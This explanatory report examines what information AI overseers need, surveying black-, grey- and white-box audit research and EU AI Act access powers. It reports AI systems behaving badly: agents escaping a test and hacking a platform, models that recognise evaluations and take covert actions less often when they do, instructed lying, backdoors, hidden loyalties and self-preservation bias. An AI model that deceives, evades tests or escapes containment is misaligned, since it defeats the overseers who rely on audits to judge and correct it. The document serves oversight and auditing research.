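# Access to Information for Those Who Oversee AI Systems, and What Parliamentary Intelligence Committees Show About It

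## Who oversees AI systems, and what is a right of access?

Overseeing an AI system means checking it from outside the team that builds or runs it. An overseer may want to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon, whether it treats job applicants fairly, or whether the company that trained it follows its own safety rules. The term "oversight" has been used for longer in the study of intelligence services. Wills and Buckland (2012) define it in *Access to Information by Intelligence and Security Service Oversight Bodies* as scrutiny that measures an organisation against set criteria and leads to recommendations or orders. They distinguish this from management and control, which mean taking part in the decisions. The definition fits AI well enough because an overseer does not train the model or choose its release date.

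An overseer needs information to check anything, and the developer holds most of it. This matters most for "frontier" systems, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Most outside assessments of these systems rely on what the company publishes and on the product it sells. Brundage and colleagues think this is not enough, because an outsider often cannot tell under what conditions the company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. But they also accept that many of the details should stay confidential, which means somebody has to see information that the public does not.

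### The overseers

Regulators enforce the law, and they can usually order a change or impose a fine. Their powers over AI are often scattered. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes many regulators that each deal with some harms from AI, with no single body co-ordinating them. A regulator may also lack the power to get access to a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, lists a lack of statutory powers for model access as the second of ten gaps in the British arrangements.

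Government testing institutes evaluate what AI models can do. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. These institutes are outside the developers but still part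 of government. According to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November 2026, *AP sources* (2026), CAISSI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

Evaluators are outside people or organisations that a developer hires or admits to test its models or examine its safety claims. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for a London defence think tank, names several. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR measures how much substantial work an AI can carry out, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees three functions for such groups: confirming that the developer's own tests are sound, testing its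 claims by independent methods, and adding skills or capacity that it lacks. An evaluator serving the third function is close to a contractor. Brundage and colleagues report that access to non-public material usually comes through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. There is also dispute over who deserves trust in this role. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk.

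An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's, to examine what outsiders cannot, such as how the company uses its own unreleased models. One tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic on behalf of METR. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the assignment was to imagine being an evil version of the company's model, Claude, and work out how to get away with launching a rogue copy of itself inside the company.

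Legislators write the rules for everyone else and question the people who apply them. They seldom examine a model themselves, so they mostly learn about AI systems from other people. On 4 September 2026 the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the minister for AI after several OpenAI agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. The letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked among other things what reporting requirements covered such an incident, and set a date for the reply. Three days later the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the AI Security Institute that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. In October the same committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then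 four developers, then the institute, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In the United States, three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of a bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations. The bill is not law. One sponsor said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes", in the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

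### A right and a permission

An access right is a claim to information that the holder must meet, unlike a permission, which the holder chooses to grant and may withdraw.

Dutch law provides a clear example of a right of access. The country's intelligence services act of 2002 obliged ministers, the heads of the services and everyone else involved in carrying out the act to give the review committee all the information it requested, along with any other help the committee "deems necessary". The committee, rather than the services, judged what it needed. CAISSI, by contrast, depends on developers' permission. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its task is to establish "voluntary agreements" with developers, which companies can decline to sign. Its agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are of this kind.

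Permission can yield as much access as a right. Developers frequently give the American centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which reveal more than the public product does. Overseers with strong rights do not use them every day. Wills and Buckland call trust the most important facilitator of access, and they treat compulsion as a last resort because frequent use of it breeds resistance. A right matters when the developer or the agency would prefer that nobody looked, because the overseer can then insist instead of only asking again or complaining. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, criticised its country's arrangements on this ground in July 2026. According to MLex's summary, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the AI Security Institute has world-class technical capacity but still relies on companies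 to co-operate voluntarily, and the group wants a regulator that can compel access.

A statute can also appear to grant a right of access without granting one. Wills and Buckland distinguish the power to demand information from the power to request it. If the law only lets a committee request a file, the agency has no legal duty to hand it over.

### The six parts of an access right

Wills and Buckland find that a typical access law has five elements: a right to demand or request information, a duty on the holder to comply, powers and methods for obtaining the information, any limits, and a duty to volunteer certain information. For AI, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about the model, and time. Rearranging these elements and adding the overseer's freedom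 to speak gives six parts for assessing any access arrangement, including one based only on permission.

1. Who may look. A law or contract can admit a whole organisation or a few named people. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, suggest showing some material only to part of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. Assistants matter here too, since senior overseers often have no time to read detailed files themselves.

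2. At what. The answer may include the model, documents, premises and people. It also matters who decides what is relevant. If the developer or agency does, it can steer the inquiry without refusing anything.

3. When. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators get anything from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 working days. Timing also covers whether the overseer has to ask first. Wills and Buckland add that delay can do as much damage as an outright refusal.

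4. With what means. These are tools, computing power, expert staff and legal powers. Dutch and Belgian intelligence reviewers have offices on the services' own premises, where they log in to the files directly. An AI evaluator on an ordinary commercial account may run into a cap on the number of queries before the results mean anything statistically.

5. What they may say afterwards, and to whom. This includes whether they may tell anyone that they met with a refusal.

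6. Who decides if the holder refuses. Wills and Buckland want the decision to rest with the responsible minister, not the service alone, and they want written reasons and a route to the courts. Otherwise the body under scrutiny is the gatekeeper for its own inspection.

A generous answer on one part does not make up for a poor one on another. An evaluator who may examine everything, but only for three days and without publishing anything, does little for the public. Checking each part also makes vague promises easier to spot. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what that means in practice. Even with good answers on every part, overseers have to know what to look for, and they cannot always tell when an agency has hidden or destroyed a record.

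### How deep the overseer can look

A developer can give an overseer different levels of access to a model. The usual terms for these levels come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets them out for AI. In an invented example, a company has trained a language model called Heron and plans to release it next month. An overseer wants to know whether Heron could help a novice grow a dangerous virus.

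With black-box access, she can only send Heron questions and read its replies. She asks a question in 500 different ways, and Heron refuses each time. She can't tell whether Heron lacks the information or has it and is refusing to give it, in which case another phrasing might work. Developers sometimes also let evaluators read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This can help her distinguish the two cases, and Charnock and colleagues still count it as black-box access.

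With grey-box access, the overseer also sees some internal signals. A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next word and then picking one. She can now see that Heron gives a probability of one in a thousand to starting its reply with a word that opens a list of instructions. At that rate, 500 tries would produce no failures about six times in ten, so her earlier result was weak evidence. A product with millions of users would fail often. Some forms of grey-box access also include some of the model's activations, the values it computes internally as it processes a text.

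White-box access gives the overseer full access to the model. She can examine its weights (the numbers set by training), all its activations, and its gradients, which show how small changes would alter the output. She can also retrain a copy of Heron on a few hundred examples of compliance until it stops refusing, and then repeat her questions. If the copy gives correct laboratory steps, the original model already had the knowledge. Casper and colleagues describe a variant, "de facto" white-box access, in which she could run any analysis she liked but could not copy the weights. This is one form of structured access, a general term for technical arrangements that let an overseer analyse a model or data without obtaining a copy.

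Outside-the-box information is material about Heron other than the model itself. It might include a training data list that includes several hundred virology papers, the results of an internal test in which an earlier version answered half the questions, or an engineer's recollection that the team dropped a safety filter to meet a deadline. She could not reliably recover any of this from the weights, and having it would not let her question the model.

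Writers define white-box access differently. Hurel and colleagues include training data and development documents, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the source code and training procedure but typically not the data. Casper and colleagues treat all such material as separate from white-box access. Their division is more useful because a company can give access to its model but not its records, or the reverse. There is less disagreement about the minimum an auditor needs than the titles suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, and this is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that a rigorous audit needs more. Experiments are needed to measure how much more each level of access reveals.

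### Why compare AI audits with intelligence committees?

Parliamentary committees that oversee intelligence services have for decades been in much the same position as those who oversee AI. The service holds the secrets and knows far better than the committee which files exist and what they mean. It can also argue that disclosure would do real harm, because exposing a source may put a life at risk and exposing a method may help a hostile service. An AI developer can make a similar argument, because anyone who steals a model's weights has the model, and a leaked account of how to get around its safeguards would help attackers. In both settings the claim of harm is sometimes true and sometimes a convenient excuse, and the overseer cannot easily tell which without seeing the material. Wills and Buckland warn that incomplete access can create a false sense of accountability, and that oversight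 with "blind spots" may be more harmful than none. An AI audit that the public wrongly believes to be complete carries the same danger.

Intelligence oversight is an imperfect comparison for AI oversight. An intelligence service is part of the state and answers to a minister, while a developer is usually a private company with competitors, and many of its overseers are private organisations too. An evaluator can also put the same question to a model a thousand times, whereas a committee cannot rerun a covert operation. The foreword to Born and Wills's handbook *Overseeing Intelligence Services* (2012) acknowledges that parliamentarians often lack the time, expertise and independence for oversight, and urges them to call on expert bodies. The comparison is therefore more useful for the terms of access, such as who may refuse it and who may speak, than for the techniques of testing a model.

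## What does an AI overseer need to see?

The access an overseer needs depends on what she wants to find out. She can check whether a hiring model recommends men more often than women with little more than a large number of its recommendations. To check whether a company ran a safety test the way its report describes, she needs the company's records, however much time she has with the model. Her needs also depend on when the oversight takes place. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

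People arguing about access have often treated it as a single scale, from black-box at the bottom to white-box at the top, with evaluators asking for more and developers offering less. Recent experiments begin to show where on that scale more access helps, and where more queries would work just as well.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues began the current debate in 2024, when most known outside audits of leading models relied on black-box access. Google had defended such audits in 2021 while lobbying over a draft of the EU's AI Act. It wrote that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

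Their main point is that nobody can try every prompt, so an evaluator's results depend on which ones she chooses as relevant. Her tests can prove that a model is able to give a harmful answer, but they can't prove that it never will. Black-box tests are unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers, such as a certain phrase, that switch on a behaviour). A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the flaw. Products usually combine a model with filters that check its inputs and outputs. In the invented case of Heron, the model that might help a novice grow a virus, a refusal could come from a filter even if the model itself would answer.

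White-box access gives the evaluator better ways to search, because a program can follow the model's gradients towards a harmful answer instead of guessing at prompts. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way, although the attackers could not see inside either model. They computed the attacks using an open model's gradients, and the attacks also worked on the closed models. This shows that gradients are powerful, but also that an evaluator who lacks access to a model's gradients can sometimes use another model's instead.

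Activations can help answer questions that examples alone cannot settle. Casper and colleagues imagine an evaluator who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can only compare its answers to users who say they are conservative or liberal, and hope that her examples are typical. With white-box access, she can train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no internal record of users' politics and so cannot pander to them. This is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of even-handed answers. If the classifier succeeds, she learns less, because the model may register a user's politics without letting them affect its answers.

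All this comes from a survey of techniques. The survey shows that white-box access makes some tests possible, but it does not measure how much more reliable an audit becomes with each increase in access. Casper and colleagues conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, and that closer scrutiny calls for deeper access.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues turned the scale into a specification in January 2026. They propose three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time to use both. Each higher level includes everything in the one below.

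| | Level 1: black-box | Level 2: grey-box, adds | Level 3: white-box, adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; versions from several points in training; a version without refusal training; chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Retraining on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks words; word probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations and gradients; retraining towards an objective the evaluator defines; full access to the filters |
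| Training data | Topics and sources left out; topics with dangerous uses left in; the intended behaviour of the model | Nothing further | Detailed contents of the datasets; how the company selected and filtered them |
| Deployment | The standing instructions given to the model; its tools and permissions | Configuration of tools and data connections; settings used when it runs | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
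| Internal tests | The company's assertions about its tests | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of them; the design and measured performance of the filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; data used to teach refusals; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

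Charnock and colleagues suggest level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, level 2 for a significant jump in capability, and level 3 when the decision to release depends on the results. They match the levels to the "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" standards in the EU's code of practice, although they acknowledge the code can be read in other ways.

Level 1 already gives an evaluator much more than a customer gets. With a version of Heron that has no refusal training, the overseer could answer most of its question about viruses without seeing the model's internals. Researchers also define the access labels differently. Charnock and colleagues place retraining on the evaluator's own data at the grey-box level, whereas Casper and colleagues count all retraining as white-box. A developer and an evaluator who agree on "grey-box access" may therefore mean different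 things, and they would do better to list each item of access the evaluator will get.

Charnock and colleagues based the levels on existing literature, discussions with experts and the wording of the code. They also argue that one aspect of access does not replace another. For example, an evaluator who has the full training dataset would still find it very hard to detect a backdoor by querying the model. They allow for limited substitution, since access to word probabilities can partly make up for a short evaluation by giving a firm estimate from fewer samples.

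### Measuring what access adds

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measure these trades directly. They use a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor, training it on labelled examples of one audit task and testing it on new ones. They vary three resources together: access (how much of the audited model the probe can see), data (how many queries it can use) and compute (the probe's size). They train a new probe for every combination, 64 times over, and look for combinations that perform equally well. If a probe with more data and less access performs as well as one with less data and more access, an overseer could accept either combination.

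Two of the three tasks use a score called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It measures how often the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. When lies are rare, most of the alarms an overseer receives can be false even if the detector has a high score. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 100,000 replies were lies, it would catch 90 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

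#### Fairness gaps

The first task is to estimate how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups. If a hiring model recommends 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and allowed the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest probes, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access to the model's internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

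The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mostly needs enough outputs to estimate it. If she just compared the averages, with 50 queries per group and recommendation rates near one half, her estimate would typically be off by about 0.1. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take 5,000 queries per group. A developer who gives her access to the model's activations but caps the number of queries therefore helps her very little with this question.

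#### Swapped answers

In the second task, the developer may cheat by sending back the model's answer to a different query from the one the auditor submitted. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and chose substitute queries that had the opposite answer, that the model was about equally confident in, and that otherwise resembled the original queries as closely as possible.

An auditor who sees only the final yes or no scores about 0.50, which is chance, regardless of how many queries she makes or how large her probe is. A yes or no carries no trace of the query that produced it. Seeing the raw score behind the answer adds 0.08, averaged over all amounts of data and compute. Adding the layer of the network nearest the output contributes another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, presumably because it still holds details of the query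 that later layers have discarded. Together, these steps bring the average to about 0.69. That average includes runs with a single query per model, which stayed near chance at every level of access. Beyond about 100 queries, more data helped little.

Detection also depends on how skillfully the developer picks substitutes. When the researchers picked them only for their closeness to the original query, the model's confidence on them was noticeably low, and the raw score alone gave nearly perfect detection. The experiment also assumes that the developer runs the queries and passes on the results. An overseer who can run the model herself and confirm that it is the right one does not need to detect a swap.

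#### Lies

The third task uses four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asks whether a statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. The model has hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gives the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe receives the question and the reply, but not the instructions. With more access, it also receives a summary of the word probabilities, and then the activations of up to six layers, starting near the output.

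With 3,000 transcripts and no view of the layers, the probe reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.92. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, it reached 0.98. The score of 0.90 includes the word probabilities, so it describes grey-box access, and the reply text alone gave 0.86. Each layer after the first added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The averages conceal large differences between the models, as the scores for the largest probe show:

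| Model | Text only, 3,000 transcripts | Text and word probabilities, 3,000 | One layer added, 100 | One layer added, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

On Mistral, more data made up for the missing layer. On Gemma, more data and access to the layer worked equally well. On Qwen, nothing worked nearly as well as access to the model's internals. A regulator who based an access rule on tests of Gemma would require too little access to Qwen.

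The experiment may understate what black-box auditors can do and overstate what access to internals adds. The text-only probe uses little more than word counts from a reply, while an auditor with an encyclopedia would know that Bishkek is a city. Goyal and colleagues accept that other methods may do better with the same resources. The activations come from a model that had just read an order to deceive, so the probe that uses them may partly be detecting the order.

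The results on unfamiliar lies support the same conclusion. Goyal and colleagues tested the trained probes on three other kinds of lies, in which a model denies knowing something after the user announces a harmful purpose, deliberately picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, or misdescribes its own character. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, which is no better than chance and worse than with word probabilities alone. More training data made the probes with access to the layers slightly worse on unfamiliar lies. Deeper access still helped with some of these lies, raising the score for Qwen from 0.63 to 0.87 on false denials of knowledge.

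Goyal and colleagues' conclusion that access, data and compute can partly replace one another is closer to Charnock and colleagues' view than it first appears. Queries can replace access only if the outputs contain the answer, which they do for fairness gaps but not for swapped answers. In the lie results, nearly all the benefit came from a single layer near the output, yet Charnock and colleagues grant activations only at level 3, along with gradients, full datasets and internal reports. A developer who refuses level 3 as a whole could still offer the activations from that one layer.

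### Looking for an unknown problem

In all three tasks the auditor knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. Evaluators often have neither, and the evidence on what helps them in that case is mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. The result does not show whether the first team needed the weights, the data or both.

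*AuditBench* (2026), by contrast, got its best results from black-box tools with extra software around the queries. It planted hidden behaviours in models and gave an AI auditing agent different tools for finding them. Tools that read activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. Current methods for reading activations may be too weak to make good use of white-box access. If so, that access will become more useful as the methods improve, but an overseer who gets it today should not expect it to beat a well-organised set of queries.

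Information about the model can matter more than either. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a fixed set of query-based techniques detected a model's hidden loyalty only after the auditors learned whom it served.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators who test a model's behaviour assume that it will act the same way in use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing group AVERI, argues that this assumption is failing. Several recent models have written in their chain of thought that they seem to be in a test. A model that can deceive and can recognise a test might behave well during the test and differently afterwards, in which case a good result would be little evidence of how it behaves in use.

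The best evidence comes from an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on the company's o3 model. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and counted how often it then took covert actions. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment needed more than standard black-box access, because an ordinary user cannot edit a model's reasoning, but it did not require reading the model's activations.

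For activations, Apollo relies on Anthropic's work on its Claude Mythos Preview model. The model's output expressed suspicion of a test in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read its internal state found signs of suspicion in 6.5%. An evaluator who reads only the chain of thought would miss most of these cases. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of suspicion by steering, which means changing a model's activations as it runs, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

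Apollo concludes that evaluators need at least the raw chain of thought, the model's activations, versions of the model with weaker safeguards, and the ability to retrain it. It also argues that if a company steers its own models during safety tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Outside evaluators should get whatever access the company's own testers had, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo tests models for developers and would benefit from these rules, but its argument can be judged on the evidence.

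That evidence is less settled than Apollo's case suggests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) examines QwQ-32B, an open model, and finds that recognising a test and refusing a harmful request partly depend on the same internal mechanisms. Steering the model away from recognising tests can therefore directly weaken its refusals. The model then behaves worse because the researchers have damaged its safeguards, but they may wrongly conclude that it had behaved well only because it recognised the test. A more precise intervention restored some of the refusals while the model still did not mention being tested.

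Other studies find that recognising a test matters less, or in more complicated ways. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing recognition did not raise the measured bias in any model that the researchers could steer. Pushing one model towards recognition lowered its score from 56.7% to 39.9%, so recognition can make a model look safer even where it had not distorted the original result. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates recognition of safety tests from recognition of capability tests. Both have only been shown to correlate with more refusals, and a single figure for "awareness" can change while the part relevant to safety stays the same. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on behaviour as mixed, but also finds a gap between models' written output and what their activations indicate, which supports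 Apollo's warning about relying on the chain of thought.

The diminishing returns that Goyal and colleagues found do not refute Apollo either. Their detectors needed just one layer to detect lies, though in the task with swapped answers the layer nearest the input was also useful. These results for lies do not show which layers would reveal that a model has recognised a test. The detectors' worse performance on unfamiliar lies is a more serious problem for Apollo, because a detector trained on known signs of recognition could fail in the same way on new ones. Access to activations would then falsely reassure overseers.

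The evidence supports a narrower claim than Apollo's. To find out whether a model behaves well because it recognises the test, an evaluator has to change that recognition and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which she cannot do with queries alone. This does not show that every evaluation needs white-box access, or that recognition has distorted every black-box result, as Apollo asks evaluators to assume. The demand for equal access is easier to defend, because an evaluator who cannot steer a model has no way to check a result that a company reports having obtained by steering.

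### What only the company's records can show

Suppose Heron's developer reports an internal test in which the model failed 95 of 100 virology tasks. The overseer has full white-box access, repeats the test, and sees the model fail only 60. She now knows that the reported figure is a poor guide to the model she tested, but not why the results differ. The company may have tested an earlier version, left the safety filters on, allowed only one attempt at each task, or dropped runs in which the model completed more of the tasks. To find out, she needs the full report, the transcripts, and the model version and settings used in each run, and she needs to talk to the people who ran the test.

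Companies can disclose everything about their own tests or as little as a yes or no. At the low end, Charnock and colleagues describe bare attestations, in which a company only confirms a statement about its results. An evaluator cannot check such a statement. A description of the methods lets her judge whether the test was sensible. Full reports and transcripts let her see whether a low score reflects a real limit of the model or a weak attempt to draw out its best performance.

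One weakness of records is that the developer keeps them. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by how much auditors must take on trust. At the lowest of their four levels of assurance, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion. The top two levels are not yet feasible. To move up, auditors need several kinds of evidence that they can compare, including governance records, staff interviews and accounts of how the company used its computing power. The computing accounts can reveal a test run that is missing from a report, because the run still used processor time.

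An overseer needs the training data to answer some questions that can't be settled by examining the model. Casper and colleagues point to researchers who found hateful material and images of child abuse in widely used datasets by examining the data directly. An overseer also needs the data to judge whether the developer broke copyright law, or whether the training material included the test questions, in which case a high score reflects memorization. Overseers need minutes, messages and testimony to establish who decided to release the model, what they knew, and whether they followed the company's own safety policy. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company by tests of one model, since a model can do harm inside the company without ever being released to the public.

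### Matching the question to the access

The table below lists the least access an overseer needs to answer each question, given enough time and queries. The entries on fairness, swapped answers and lies are based on measured comparisons. Those on jailbreaks, hidden capabilities and backdoors are based on surveys of techniques, including *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), which sorts methods by the access each requires. Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box evaluation to biology without a microscope, which fits backdoors better than fairness gaps.

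| Audit question | Least access that can answer it | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Do the model's decisions differ between groups on average? | Black-box, with many queries | Goyal and colleagues found that internals add little |
| Can users get past the safeguards? | Black-box, on the product as sold | One success proves that they can; failures do not prove that they cannot |
| What could the model do without its safeguards? | Black-box, on a version without refusal training | Retraining can bring out abilities that prompts miss |
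| How often does a rare failure occur? | Grey-box: word probabilities | Queries alone can do it if the overseer can afford enough of them |
| Did the developer pass on the model's real answers? | Grey-box: raw scores for a crude swap, activations for a careful one | Unnecessary if the overseer runs the right model herself |
| Is a reply a lie? | Black-box if she can check the facts; otherwise activations from one layer and labelled examples | No level of access was reliable on unfamiliar kinds of lie |
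| Does the model behave well because it recognises the test? | Power to edit its reasoning; activations and steering if it does not voice its suspicion | Steering may weaken refusals directly |
| Does the model contain a backdoor? | Gradients, according to Tlaie and Farrell | A search that finds nothing does not rule one out |
| Did the company run an internal test as it reported? | Outside-the-box: full reports, transcripts, run records and staff | The developer keeps the records, so the overseer has to compare several kinds |
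| What did the model learn from? | Outside-the-box: the training data | A summary of topics will not reveal individual harmful or copyrighted items |
| Did the company follow its own safety policy? | Outside-the-box: governance records and staff interviews | Access to the model does not help |

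## What access does the law give AI overseers?

The European Commission can now order a developer to open a model to almost every kind of test described so far. Few other overseers have comparable powers. American states require companies to publish documents, and a federal agency can demand records after something has gone wrong. The British and American testing institutes depend on the companies' consent for access.

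### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act assigns models and systems to different supervisors. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which also check ordinary products for safety, supervise most "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants.

#### Opening up a general-purpose model

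The Commission usually has to start by requesting information under Article 91. It can ask for the documentation that the Act requires a developer to keep, and for any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to send a request. The developer must answer by a deadline, and it remains responsible for a false or incomplete answer even if its lawyers wrote it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot otherwise tell whether a developer is meeting its duties.

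Article 92 extends access to the model itself. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient. Even without finding such a gap, it may evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. In both cases the AI Office first consults a board of national representatives, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

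The Act is vague about how deep these tests may go. It mentions APIs (interfaces through which a program can query a model), source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added the details in July 2026. The Commission may ask for access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while using the model, which seems to cover steering and similar interventions on models that recognise a test. Finally, it may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, so its experts could now legally get the equal access that Apollo Research calls for.

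Some of the rules deal with less obvious ways of obstructing a test. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds, and the developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also order the developer to stop logging what the evaluators do, since the logs would show the developer the test questions.

In the invented case of Heron, the AI Office might first ask for the transcripts of the company's virology tests. If the company sent only a summary, the Office could demand access by a fixed date to the weights and to any version without refusal training that employees use. If the company refused, the Commission could fine it under Article 101 of the Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk up to €300 million. Misleading answers to an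 information request carry the same maximum.

Fining a company takes time because the Commission must first send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the company can challenge the decision in court. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose the fine. Formal steps, such as a request for access, restart that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, once it has made a preliminary finding that the company broke the law.

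The rules on experts could create a shortage of them. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Many evaluators gained their experience of frontier models by working for developers. A contract with a provider does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the developer under evaluation may object to the choice of expert.

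Articles 91 and 92 also contain no provisions on interviewing staff or entering a company's offices. The Commission can send the company written questions, but if it asks why a team dropped a safety filter, the answer from the company's lawyers may be very different from what an engineer on that team would say.

#### High-risk systems

For high-risk systems, Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities "full access" to the provider's documentation and to the datasets used to train, validate and test the system, as far as their tasks require. The authorities can also use older powers from product-safety law, including inspecting without notice and obtaining product samples, and the Act lets them do both remotely.

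An authority can see a system's source code only as a last resort. It must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and must first have exhausted the tests and checks it can make from the data and documents, or found them insufficient. This restriction matters little when the authority wants to know, say, whether a hiring tool favours men, since it can find that out from the tool's recommendations.

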